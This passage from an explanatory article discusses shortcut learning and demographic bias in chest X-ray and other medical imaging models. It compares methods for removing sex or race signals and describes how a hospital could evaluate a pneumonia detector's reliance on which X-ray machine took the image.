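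Differences in beam direction between groups could still contribute to underdiagnosis. Suppose a model misses 15% of sick patients when the beam enters from the front and 30% when it enters from the back, because it associates entry from the back with healthier people. If the sick patients in each group are imaged from the back as often as the group as a whole, the model would miss 18.6% of sick White patients and 19.7% of sick Black patients. A gap much larger than one percentage point would need other causes.

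Some of the signal might also be biological. An expert panel in the same study linked one race classifier to the appearance of bones. The panel could not tell whether this reflected biology, nutrition, the environment or an unmeasured artifact, so the causal test is inconclusive.

Bachina (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* that networks trained in the US to recognise sex and age also worked on X-rays from other countries, but predictions of race there differed substantially from national census figures. This suggests that the race signal is partly local, although a hospital's patients may not resemble the national population.

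A difference in accuracy between acquisition settings does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* describes a later study by Lotter's team in which the settings of breast X-rays affected radiologists as well as AI. Some settings may make disease harder to see. In that case, the remedy is a better image, because removing information about the settings would not make the disease more visible.

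### Whether removal helps at a new hospital

Many methods for making models fairer try to remove information about race, sex or age. MIT News (2024) reports that the models that predicted these attributes best also had the largest differences in error rates between groups. Retraining reduced these differences when the test patients came from the same hospital as the training data, but the differences reappeared at other hospitals. Haoran Zhang, one of the lead authors, told MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on data from their own patients.

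*Drop the shortcuts* reports that altering the training images made race harder to detect and the models fairer. One of its fairness measures compares how well predicted risks match actual risks in each group. This measure can be misleading for small groups, and only 4.3% of patients in the paper's chest X-ray collection were Asian, compared with 75.8% who were White.

Larger models have not removed the problem. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a model trained on both images and text underdiagnosed female, younger and Black patients in five public collections. The gaps between groups were larger than those of radiologists. The model also encoded more information about race than radiologists could extract from the images, but this does not establish that race caused the gaps.

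### What removal costs

Müller and Berens compared ways of removing a known signal. In their chest X-ray experiment, 95% of the training images showed either patients of one sex with fluid around the lungs or patients of the other sex without it. The simplest remedy, rebalancing, repeats images of the rare combinations of sex and diagnosis until the two are no longer linked.

Other methods change the network. Most of those tested divide its features into one set for the diagnosis, z₁, and another for sex, z₂. Training then minimises

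L = L_class + λ D(z₁, z₂),

where L_class is the usual penalty for wrong predictions of diagnosis and sex, D measures how strongly the two sets depend on each other, and λ sets the weight of that dependence. The methods differ in how they calculate D. The adversarial method instead keeps a single set of features and trains it so that a second classifier can't predict sex from it.

The table gives the AUC for fluid on the collection's standard test images and on a set in which the link with sex was reversed. It also shows how often a simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the diagnosis features. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

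| Method | AUC, standard test | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |
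| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 5 |

Rebalancing achieved nearly all of the gain, although the model's features still revealed sex fairly often. Adding distance correlation removed most of the remaining information about sex but raised the AUC on the reversed set by only 0.01, well within the variation between training runs. Distance correlation helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern, where it raised the AUC on the reversed set from 0.90 to 0.98. Maximum mean discrepancy did worse than no remedy on the standard chest X-ray test.

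None of these test sets kept the 95% link, so the results don't show the main drawback of removal. At a hospital where the link held, a rule that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of 0.95. The best networks in the table reached 0.88, so a model that ignored sex would lose at least 0.07 in AUC there. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how likely the link is to break and on what happens to the patients who don't fit it.

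The benefit also shrinks when the link between the unwanted signal and the diagnosis is weaker. On the retinal scans, clear gains appeared only when the noise pattern matched the diagnosis in at least 90% of cases. With chest X-rays, several methods already helped at 70%. All the methods need a record of the unwanted signal for every training image, and Müller and Berens tested them on only one signal at a time. They warn that a network may switch to another shortcut when it can no longer use the first, as happened with the knee X-rays.

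### Evidence that would settle a case

Before a hospital can decide whether its pneumonia detector should be allowed to use signs that an image came from a portable X-ray machine, it has to decide what the detector is for. If the detector sorts images so that radiologists see urgent cases sooner, the most important patients are those whose pneumonia nobody suspects yet, and many of them can walk to the X-ray department.

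The hospital then needs to know whether the machine affects the detector's output. Some patients have images from both machines taken within a few hours, and comparing each patient's two outputs would give a good indication. Positioning would still differ, and some patients' illness may have changed in between. If the machine has almost no effect, the detector may recognise which machine was used without relying on that information.

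If the effect is large, the hospital should check how strongly the machine is linked with pneumonia on its own wards and whether that link has changed over the years. It should also measure sensitivity separately for each machine at the cutoff it plans to use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 80% and 70%, it would need about 290 confirmed pneumonia cases from each machine.

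The most useful evidence comes from comparing the detector with a second one trained on data in which pneumonia is equally common on both machines. Running both on the same patients shows how many cases each one misses and in which groups of patients. If the second detector finds more unsuspected pneumonia without many more false alarms, the first detector's reliance on the machine is an error for this purpose. If the second does no better for any group and worse overall, the hospital has a reason to keep the first and to repeat the comparison whenever it changes how it uses its machines.

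The result may also be mixed. The second detector might find five more cases among walking patients but miss eight more on the wards. More data would make these numbers more precise, but someone would still have to decide which patients matter more. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that people with different interests, including developers and intended users, should define such tests together.
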